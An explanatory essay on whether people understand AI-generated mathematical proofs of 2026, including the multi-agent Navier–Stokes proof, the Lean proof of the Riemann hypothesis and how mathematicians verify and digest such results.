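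These results are purely theoretical and concern whether a judge can reach correct verdicts. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the method as empirically untested and calls for trials with people.

### Does insight need shared context?

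None of these studies tested whether a person could explain an answer, adapt it to a new case or predict when it would fail. The disagreement about understanding is therefore based mostly on arguments and on evidence from outside the laboratory.

Critics of factored cognition think insight depends on one person having a lot of context. Someone who knows a subject will notice when a fact she learned last week matters for today's question. A worker who has handed in her answer and left can't do this, even if she knew exactly what a later worker needed. Ought's researchers recognized this difficulty as early as 2018. A student solving a problem halfway through a math textbook uses concepts she built up over many easier exercises, and the researchers weren't sure what could replace those concepts in a group whose members have 15 minutes each.

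Defenders reply that the group can divide the planning as well. One worker can ask which approach would suit the problem, and another can carry out the chosen approach. Workers can also pass on references to long notes, so a short answer needn't leave out everything else the group has learned. Meyerson and colleagues have tried a version of divided planning in which some agents propose ways to divide a problem and others vote on them. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, although good ways to divide multiplication are already well known.

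The reply works for the proof that 30 divides n⁵ − n. One worker could ask what 2, 3 and 5 have in common, and another could explain Fermat's little theorem to her within 15 minutes. But the first worker would need to have seen all three reports and suspected there was something to ask. Other proofs work for reasons that take longer to understand. Scholze did not see why his own argument about liquid vector spaces works until about two years after he had worked on the proof.

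A 2018 experiment gives the critics some support. Over a hundred volunteer programmers worked in relay on 40 mathematical puzzles, each with ten minutes before passing the code and notes to someone new. They solved four. On another puzzle, a one-line bug survived to the end of a chain of 41 people because it was hard to find in ten minutes. The organizers didn't think the experiment settled much, because the players were inexperienced and most puzzles got little attention. One participant recalled sometimes needing all ten minutes just to read what others had tried. He made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for primes. He could do that without understanding the rest of the puzzle, because someone before him had understood enough of it to know the test was needed.

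## How well do people understand the proofs that AI produced in 2026?

Unlike the programmers in that relay, who could only leave notes for whoever came next, the thousands of AI agents that OpenAI ran in September 2026 could exchange messages while they worked. In less than four days they resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Proof checkers accepted both proofs. Mathematicians can explain the plan of the Navier–Stokes proof fairly well, but they can say very little about why the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though a human expert guided the work for months.

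### How the agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. People use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. Nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, works against this because it tends to smooth out the motion.

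The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered a million-dollar prize for solving the problem, asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist, in infinite space for A and in a space that repeats periodically for B. Under statements C and D, solutions in these two settings can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

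According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began work on the problem on September 1, after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. It assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. OpenAI also tried some problems it considered easier, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler question for about 50 hours and found a singularity that needs no outside force.

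OpenAI then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that proved C and D had received some of these insights and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce and check a formal proof in Lean.

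The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or roughly eight a second, so no person could have followed the conversation as it happened. OpenAI divided the search by version and by approach, and tried to spread ideas between groups. This differs from factored cognition as Ought imagined it, in which workers know little beyond their own small task. OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the agents within a group divided up the proof.

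### What people can explain about the singularity

The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and gets longer and thinner. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the energy finite. For example, doubling the speed quadruples the kinetic energy per unit of volume, so if the moving volume also shrinks to an eighth, the total kinetic energy falls by half.

Producing a singularity would be easy if any force were allowed. We could choose any motion, put it into the equations, and define the force as whatever makes the two sides equal. But that force would normally become infinite along with the speed, and the Clay problem requires a smooth one. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity become enormous near the singularity, but they cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains.

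Much of the plan came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combine an infinite sequence of "layers", each a solution without a singularity, into a new solution that has one. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, but the force they needed was not smooth. Each layer's force was smooth, but an infinite sum of smooth functions may not be. (The waves sin x, (sin 3x)/3, (sin 5x)/5 and so on add up to a square wave, which jumps.) The remaining step was to find a sequence of layers whose forces add up to a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Clay problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

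Someone who knows this much can say what made the problem hard and see why the proof doesn't settle statement A, in which there is no outside force to balance whatever the cancellation leaves over. So people have a useful overview, although it depends heavily on work that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done by hand.

People knew much less about the details. The written proof has 166 pages and the formal one has 616,000 lines. Gamburd (2026) notes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly said they had read the proof in full. He contrasts it with a proof for the Euler equations with an outside force, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had found in August, also with AI. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of that proof to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

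### The formal proof is a different proof

Lean's check of the formal proof does not verify the 166-page written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two proofs differ in both their intermediate results and their methods.

They start with a much simpler example, the claim that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but that was no evidence that the argument they had submitted was correct.

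One of their Navier–Stokes examples is a lemma about functions on a torus, here a flat square with opposite edges joined. Given a function F with average zero, the lemma gives a function φ whose rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. We can find φ by writing F as a sum of waves, each with whole-number frequencies k₁ and k₂, and dividing the size of each wave by a constant times (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. The divisor is never zero, but it can be small, so we need to know how much the division can magnify a wave.

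We can write the divisor as a√2 + b, where a is k₁ and b is k₂ − k₁. Multiplying it by a√2 − b gives 2a² − b². This is a whole number, and it isn't zero because √2 is irrational, so its size is at least 1. The divisor's size is therefore at least 1/|a√2 − b|, so dividing by it magnifies a wave by at most a constant times its frequency. A reader who has followed this can also predict that the method would fail if the slope of the direction were rational, because some of the divisors would be zero.

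The written proof assumes bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of φ. Each extra derivative of F gives another factor of 1/r in the bound for a wave of frequency r. The four extra derivatives therefore give 1/r⁴, which the division reduces to 1/r³. The number of waves with frequency close to r is proportional to r, so together they contribute about 1/r², and the sum of these contributions is finite. The formal proof assumes bounds on m + 5 derivatives, which leaves 1/r⁴ after the division. Its estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F.

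That difference doesn't affect the theorem, since the formal proof needs only the weaker estimate. But Lean never checked the stronger one. In another example, from an argument that two solutions must be identical, the written proof cites a published theorem to bound a quantity involving pressure. The formal proof instead uses an easier fact and an additional derivative, and its final bound can't be converted into the written one.

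Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They attribute the mismatch to how an AI system makes such a translation. It revises the formal proof until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and this test doesn't compare its reasoning with the original. In effect, only the theorem's statement has to match between the paper and the code, so either proof can change without the other. A single chatbot produced the same kind of mismatch for the polynomial, so it doesn't take many agents to cause one.

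They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop and which no algorithm can solve. This result covers all possible texts, though, and the ambiguities in a particular paper may be much easier to resolve. In the two Navier–Stokes examples, GPT-6 Astra identified the discrepancies in about three minutes each, although checking them by hand took much longer. Readers can rely on the code to know that the theorem is true, but to learn why it is true they will probably read the paper, which still needs referees.

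### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Near a large number t, about one number in every ln t is prime, so adding up 1/ln t up to a limit estimates how many primes lie below it. For a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error at a million is at most about 550, and that it never grows much faster than the square root of the limit. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives Riemann's 1859 version, in which all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the primes, lie on a single line. Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis, which similarly limits the error in counting primes in sequences such as 4k + 3.

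*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as recalling that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge can trace the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov used to count points on curves over finite number systems, for which mathematicians had already proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov constructed a polynomial, or a similar function, with a repeated root at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree d whose roots each repeat M times has at most d/M distinct roots, so more repetition gives a better bound. At a repeated root the derivative is also zero, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a derivative, so Claude suggested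 imitating the repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain has about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X.

This gives an expert some idea of the plan but doesn't explain why the chain does what the proof requires. Alpöge says that he has little mastery of some of the theory and that parts of his description paraphrase Claude's summary.

Alpöge released the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. He said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news outlets repeated the figure. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he called the figure a joke three days later. The actual length is about 60,000 pages. He made the text long on purpose after deciding that he couldn't produce anything readable, and he expects most of it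 to turn out to be unnecessary. At that length, reading 20 pages a day would take more than eight years.

### How the Lean community checked it

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. As Torres summarizes them, they are whether the Lean version of the theorem means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that theorem, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day.

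The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof. To check that the proof was of the right theorem, volunteers wrote a file containing only Mathlib's statement and used two independent programs to compare it with the theorem Alpöge had proved. This guards against changed definitions. For instance, if someone redefined the zeta function to equal 1 everywhere, it would have no zeros, and the hypothesis would be trivially true.

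For the last question, volunteers exported the proof to a file that could not run any hidden code, then checked it with Lean's kernel and several other programs, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these programs have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Few theorems of any length have been checked this thoroughly.

Buzzard's questions don't include why the result is true, and he didn't suggest that answering them would explain it. A few days after the release, he said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett).

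### Did dividing the work make the proofs hard to understand?

The Riemann proof is harder to understand than the Navier–Stokes proof, even though it apparently used fewer agents, which suggests that the number of agents is not the main obstacle to understanding. Alpöge spent months steering Claude toward ideas he recognized, while OpenAI's researchers mainly chose which problems, versions and earlier results to give the agents. The comparison isn't perfect, because many copies of Claude may also have worked at once.

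A list that Terence Tao published on the day of the Riemann announcement provides a closer comparison. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) orders three new results by how "digested" they were. Alpöge worked on all three with heavy use of AI, and all three have Lean proofs.

| Result | State of the proof on November 20 |
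| --- | --- |
| Singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force | A proof that people can read |
| Singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force | A readable draft with a clear strategy, which still needs proper writing |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Only the Lean code |

The Navier–Stokes proof used a strategy that experts had expected. Alpöge and Buckmaster used numerical calculations to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. So neither the use of AI nor the existence of a Lean proof can explain the differences in the table.

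Length explains more of how well people understand these proofs. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which generalize matrices to infinitely many dimensions. Every complex matrix of size two or more maps some smaller nonzero subspace into itself, such as the line through one of its eigenvectors. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also maps some smaller, closed, nonzero subspace into itself. The paper constructs an operator with no such subspace. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified that proof themselves.

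Specialists can read all five pages of the proof about invariant subspaces, so it is surveyable. They may still not understand why it works, just as someone can check the identity for sums of two squares without learning where it came from. But they can at least start by reading the proof, which is hardly possible when a proof has 17 million lines.

But the line count exaggerates how much new argument there is. Alpöge's library builds directly only on Mathlib, so it has to include proofs of all the other number theory it uses, which a paper would cite. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has about 3,700 lines of Lean for each written page. At that rate, 17 million lines would correspond to about 4,600 pages, close to the length of the second-generation classification of the finite simple groups. This very rough estimate suggests that a careful author could greatly shorten the 60,000 pages even without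 simplifying the proof.

The range of mathematics involved is probably a bigger obstacle. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of conjectured and proven connections between number theory and other fields. Few people, if any, know all of this well. So mathematicians would have to divide the work of reading the proof even if nobody had divided the work of finding it. They will then need people who can fit the parts together, as group theorists did. In the Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, specialists in a single field could recognize the strategy.

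The Navier–Stokes proof is also easier to understand because it constructs an example. People can picture a vortex, ask what happens to its energy, and imagine changing the force. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture and the invariant subspace paper also center on examples. The Riemann hypothesis rules out zeros off the critical line, so its proof has no single object that people can examine in this way.

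Bad writing can hide ideas that are simple enough to explain. In his September statement, Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", yet he could explain the main ideas of their work on the forced Euler equations over the phone. Claude's enormous written version of the Riemann proof opens with the theorem that a real number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Gamburd points out that training AI systems with rewards from a proof checker does not favor readable proofs. Mathematicians who submit a proof to a journal also have to persuade a reader.

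There are only a few cases, and the possible causes overlap, since a proof that uses many fields will usually be long. But breadth and length fit the evidence best, with machine style making both worse, and the number of agents fits it least. Separating the work of finding a proof from the work of understanding it seems to matter more than dividing the work among agents. Gamburd observes that publishing a proof used to announce the result, identify who had contributed and show that somebody understood it, all at once. For the Navier–Stokes proof, agents found the argument, another model formalized it, and people were left to work out what it meant. Alpöge helped find the Riemann proof, but he too released it before he could explain it properly.

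### Is a proof that nobody understands still a solution?

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution. They say a genuine proof must be both logical, meaning that a mechanical procedure could check every step, and intelligible, meaning that it has ideas mathematicians can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it. De Toffoli and Duede quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which wants a proof because it gives understanding as well as certainty.

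They don't think intelligibility is enough by itself either. For example, on the day in November 2026 when Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's draft may contain good ideas, but that month only the unreadable proof established the theorem.

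De Toffoli and Duede made their case more strongly after the Riemann announcement. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they stress that a proof lets a mathematician check a claim for herself, in principle, without taking anybody's word for it. A formal proof meets this standard fairly well. Someone who runs several independent checkers on Alpöge's code has to trust some software, but she relies less on other people's word than a number theorist does when citing the classification of the finite simple groups. She still doesn't learn why the result is true.

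"Empty" is also too strong, because a theorem with a clear statement can be very useful to people who know nothing about its proof. Hales emphasizes this when he values reliability most. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". They can now drop the condition without reading the new proof. One such result, from 1976, guarantees that a fast test for primes, related to Fermat's little theorem, is always correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true.

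De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about new problems. A mathematician who wants to adapt the method, or to know which assumption it depends on most, needs to know which steps are most important to the argument. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, call the impression that experienced readers get from such features the "smell" of a proof. An argument smells good if it shows which parts are most important, which are new and which are routine. Readers use the smell to guess whether a proof is right before checking it and to judge how far it would generalize.

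In these terms, a proof that exists only as Lean code has almost no smell. This no longer matters much for deciding whether the proof is right, because checkers are more reliable than human intuition, but it matters a great deal for generalizing. A polished text written by AI may be worse in one respect. Klowden and Tao warn that such texts can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes, so a good smell tells the reader very little.

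Other mathematicians see the lack of understanding as temporary. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of people came to hear Thorne talk about the proof in Cambridge on December 1. Tao expects mathematicians to take some time to digest the proof, but notes that in this case there is a human author to ask. There are good precedents, including proofs by Euler and Gauss that later mathematicians explained with ideas from group theory.

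De Toffoli and Duede could accept all of this, since their complaint is about what the proofs provide now. The harder disagreement is over whether an explanation always exists. Gamburd fears that AI will soon produce proofs too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime. The forced Euler proof gives some reason for hope, because its first version was dreadful but its ideas could still be explained in a phone call. However, people had spent years developing those ideas by hand. Alpöge is betting that the argument for the Riemann hypothesis will become much shorter, but his code can't show whether he is right.

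## Can understanding be recovered after a proof exists?

Alpöge won part of that bet within five days. On November 25, 2026, Luke Sernau and other researchers at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that an ordinary 12-core computer can compile it in an hour or two, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

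Sernau's version is much easier to check, but somebody still has to work out why the result holds and explain it to others. Terence Tao calls this digestion. Mathematicians digested one AI result of July 2026 in about a day. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians can already explain how the theorem follows from one difficult estimate, but the estimate is much harder to explain.

### From the first proof to the right one

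Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, asks what would go wrong if mathematicians tried only to solve as many open problems as possible. They would publish many false proofs, so they also need to verify their proofs. They could then end up with verified proofs that nobody understands, so someone has to write the proofs up clearly. Even a clear paper does little for a field until other mathematicians accept the result and use it in their own work. Eventually the important results go into textbooks, often in a different form. Tao therefore divides problem solving into generation, verification, exposition, acceptance and what he calls canonicalization. He calls most of the work after verification "digestion".

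During canonicalization, mathematicians connect a result to related ones, state it in its natural generality and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". Over several generations, for example, they replaced Euler's proof of Fermat's little theorem with the modern one. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one where AI can help least, because it requires broad agreement about how to present a subject.

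AI can already help with exposition. Tao cites a test called First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online. Experts judged four AI systems' answers for correctness and writing. For seven of the problems, at least one answer needed only minor revisions or none.

However, Tao warns that a text can be too polished. When a human author struggles with a step, the paper usually shows it, perhaps in an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers learn where to slow down. An AI system may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao says he came to understand the analyst Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through his papers as a young man. But few readers are that persistent, and Thurston's difficult papers on foliations helped drive people out of the field. A text's difficulty probably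 helps readers only if it comes from the ideas.

### The Jacobian conjecture before and after digestion

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take a list of complex numbers and return another list of the same length, computing each entry with a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant is an expression in the derivatives of these polynomials. If it isn't zero at a point, the map is one-to-one near that point, meaning that different inputs there give different outputs. The conjecture is that a polynomial map whose determinant is never zero is one-to-one everywhere and has a polynomial inverse. This is easy to prove for a single number. A polynomial whose derivative is never zero has a constant derivative, so it has the form ax + b.

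Alpöge announced a counterexample with three numbers on July 20, 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. They verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle the same day. The map takes (u, v, w) to these three numbers:

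- (1 + uv)³w + v²(1 + uv)(4 + 3uv)
- v + 3u(1 + uv)²w + 3uv²(4 + 3uv)
- 2u − 3u²v − u³w

Anyone who can differentiate polynomials can confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map is not one-to-one, because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). This disproves the conjecture, but it is hard to see how anyone would find the formula. Three polynomials of degree seven can have a determinant of degree 18, which has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term. (Tao gives 1,299, apparently an arithmetic slip.) All of these must be zero, but the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

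Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation. By July 21, Tao had rewritten it with little algebraic geometry in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. His version begins by multiplying a linear polynomial, L = ax + by, and a quadratic one, Q = cx² + dxy + ey², to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as L if we multiply the other two to get Q. Three different pairs of L and Q therefore have the same product.

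But nearby pairs usually have different products. If L and Q share no factor, a small change to the pair moves the factors only slightly, and we can still tell from the product which factor was L. This fails when they share a factor. For example, L = x with Q = (x − 0.001y)(x + y) is close to L = x − 0.001y with Q = x(x + y), and both pairs have the same product. Tao excludes such cases by requiring the resultant, a²e − abd + b²c, to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a factor. Fixing its value also prevents us from doubling L and halving Q, which would leave the product unchanged.

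The pairs have five coefficients and satisfy one equation, which leaves four dimensions. To reach three, Tao allows only products in which x²y has the coefficient 1, so ad + bc = 1. He then has to show that the remaining pairs form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. If a isn't zero, b and c can be anything, and the two equations determine d and e. If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c are both 1, while d and e can be anything. Each value of a therefore leaves two free choices. Tao finds polynomial coordinates that cover both cases at once, and in these coordinates the multiplication map is essentially the announced formula.

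The three mysterious points, translated back into polynomials, are the three ways to split the cubic x²y − y³/4, which factors as y(x − y/2)(x + y/2).

| Point (u, v, w) | L | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, −1/4) | y | x² − y²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | x − y/2 | xy + y²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −x − y/2 | −xy + y²/2 |

Before this, a reader could only confirm that three points have the same image. Now she can explain why there are three, why the map is still one-to-one near each of them, and what would go wrong without the condition on the resultant. She can also adapt the construction, for example by trying polynomials of other degrees.

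One step is still not fully explained, though that is a big improvement on 1,329 unexplained cancellations. Up to symmetry, Tao could have used three kinds of linear condition on the cubic's coefficients, and only the kind he used gives ordinary three-dimensional space. He can verify this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

The explanation people found also depended on where they looked. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen worked from the formula itself and found simple properties that explain which products of the variables appear in it, but they left the coefficients as an open problem. In Tao's account, the coefficients come from multiplying L by Q and changing coordinates.

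### Other proofs that people simplified quickly

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's October post on the refutation. Earlier in October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. Strengthening a result involves adapting its argument, so it is better evidence of understanding than rewriting the proof in clearer prose.

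The proof about the Euler equations with no outside force is another example, since it was already readable when Tao made his list in November. When a research version of Claude produced a new result on the zeros of the zeta function, the number theorist Youness Lamzouri needed only three weeks to prepare a talk on it. The talk, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, was for a general mathematical audience at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn.

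These cases may make understanding look easier to recover than it is, because people write about the proofs they managed to explain. They also had advantages that other AI proofs lack. The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines, and experts on the other problems already knew most of the methods that might be relevant. Even Tao doesn't always work out a full explanation in a day. He titled his August post on a counterexample to another conjecture *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026).

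### What people have learned from the code of the Riemann proof

Jay reports that only one of the more than 175,000 files in Alpöge's code contained any comments, so readers had little help understanding the code. Volunteers who analyzed it found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including mature theories that Lean's library had never contained. Deleting unused code would have removed only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version didn't compile.

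Sernau's team therefore rewrote the proof instead of trimming it. Besides the compact edition, the team produced a readable one with about 300,000 lines of code, explanatory text and a navigation guide. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this relies on the 250,000-page figure that Alpöge later called a joke. With his actual figure of about 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives roughly 310. Neither number is reliable, because the team wrote the compact edition in as few lines as possible, so each line probably covers more of the proof than a line in the original.

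Other people made maps of the original code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows each file as a rectangle colored by field. A program guessed the fields, and its guesses agreed with a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. The page also marks where the steps in Alpöge's account seem to be, based on one volunteer's searches and partial reading. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compared the Riemann proof with four other Lean proofs. It covered the most fields, effectively 12 out of 35, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields. This fits what number theorists have said about its breadth. Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that he made the map automatically, using file names and the names of the results in each file to assign fields.

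Maps like these help people find things and decide which experts to ask, but they don't explain the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is more useful for understanding the argument because it follows the reasoning. It divides the proof into 14 components, links them to the code, and summarizes the argument in three steps.

The argument concerns a weighted sum over the powers of primes up to y, minus its expected value. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this quantity, and the wave grows like y raised to the real part of the zero. Zeros on the critical line have a real part of ½, so their waves grow like √y. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would add a wave that grows like y⁰·⁶, which is 100 times √y at y = 10²⁰.

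The first step is to prove an upper bound on such sums that grows only slightly faster than √y. The bound only needs to hold throughout some stretches from Y to Y³ᐟ², such as from a million to a billion, as long as these stretches occur arbitrarily far out. The second step is to show that a zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums exceed this bound. Limiting the sums from above is enough, roughly because a wave rises as well as falls. The third step uses a symmetry of the zeros. A zero with a real part of 0.4 would imply another with a real part of 0.6, so ruling out zeros on the right also rules them out on the left.

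A reader who follows this can explain why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, and why a weaker ceiling, such as y⁰·⁷, would still allow a zero at 0.6. Two proof checkers have also accepted this implication separately from the rest of the proof. The ceiling acts as an interface between the analysis, which specialists understand well, and the arithmetic behind it.

But the new ideas are in the arithmetic. The atlas lists the tools used to prove the ceiling, including chains of theta lifts and bounds from Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory. A reader who doesn't already know these tools learns little more than their names from the list.

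In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) links to a longer guide that he wrote with three AI systems. The guide had 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 a day later. It covers only the Riemann zeta function and aims for the style of classical number theory. Rubinstein derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. He proves the smaller estimates from published theorems. The main inequality is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. He reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright.

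Rubinstein's guide therefore becomes incomplete at about the same place as the atlas. Still, thirteen statements that number theorists can read are much more useful than thousands of files. Different specialists can each take one, test it on examples and look for a better proof. He also works through the simplest case in full, which may help in the way that the case of groups with an even number of elements helped explain McKay's proof. The guide is a working draft, and Klowden and Tao warn that AI can write polished texts with elementary mistakes.

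Jack Thorne, who researches some of the theories the proof uses, lectured on it in Cambridge on December 1, eleven days after its release. Plus Maths reports that the lecture theater was packed. In a single lecture, a speaker can explain what the hypothesis means, how it follows from a bound on sums over primes, and why Alpöge and Claude wanted a substitute for Stepanov's repeated roots. The speaker can also tell specialists which parts to read first. But one lecture is too short to teach the theories behind the bound to people who don't know them, so most of the audience would still have to take the hardest step on trust.

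### Who will do this for hundreds of results?

Tao and Thorne can't do this for every result. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, criticizes OpenAI for releasing 372 results in 719 files on October 6. If one expert needed a week for each result, the whole set would take more than seven years. Tao expects a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which AI produces proofs faster than people can explain, review or absorb them.

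People don't need to digest everything, and AI can do part of the work. Rubinstein wrote his guide with AI systems, Sernau's team used Claude, and Tao discussed the Jacobian counterexample with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. These tools probably help most with exposition, but they don't give readers more time to learn an argument well enough to use it.

Huiberts is more concerned about who takes responsibility. She thinks anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, or at least to say which steps needed new ideas and which were already known. She argues that OpenAI didn't do this and also got in the way of people who would have. Some ChatGPT users had already found some of the same results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published its versions. Mathematicians get most of the credit for being first, so someone who has lost that credit has less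 reason to finish a careful explanation. Her view that all of the more than 700 manuscripts are "easy rejects" is sweeping, but her point about incentives doesn't depend on it.

This kind of bad incentive can affect a whole field. In early September 2026, while the Navier–Stokes problem was still open, Tao warned that an AI-generated solution might contaminate it as a source of further advances. He didn't think the answer would change how engineers or weather forecasters use the equations. Much of the problem's value came from the methods people might develop while working on it, as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done with their layers. An unreadable solution removes the reward for solving the problem without giving people new methods.

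But people can still learn from a problem after it is solved. The Jacobian counterexample gave people a construction to vary, and the conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Understanding is most at risk when a proof is too long to absorb quickly and people get little credit for trying to understand it.

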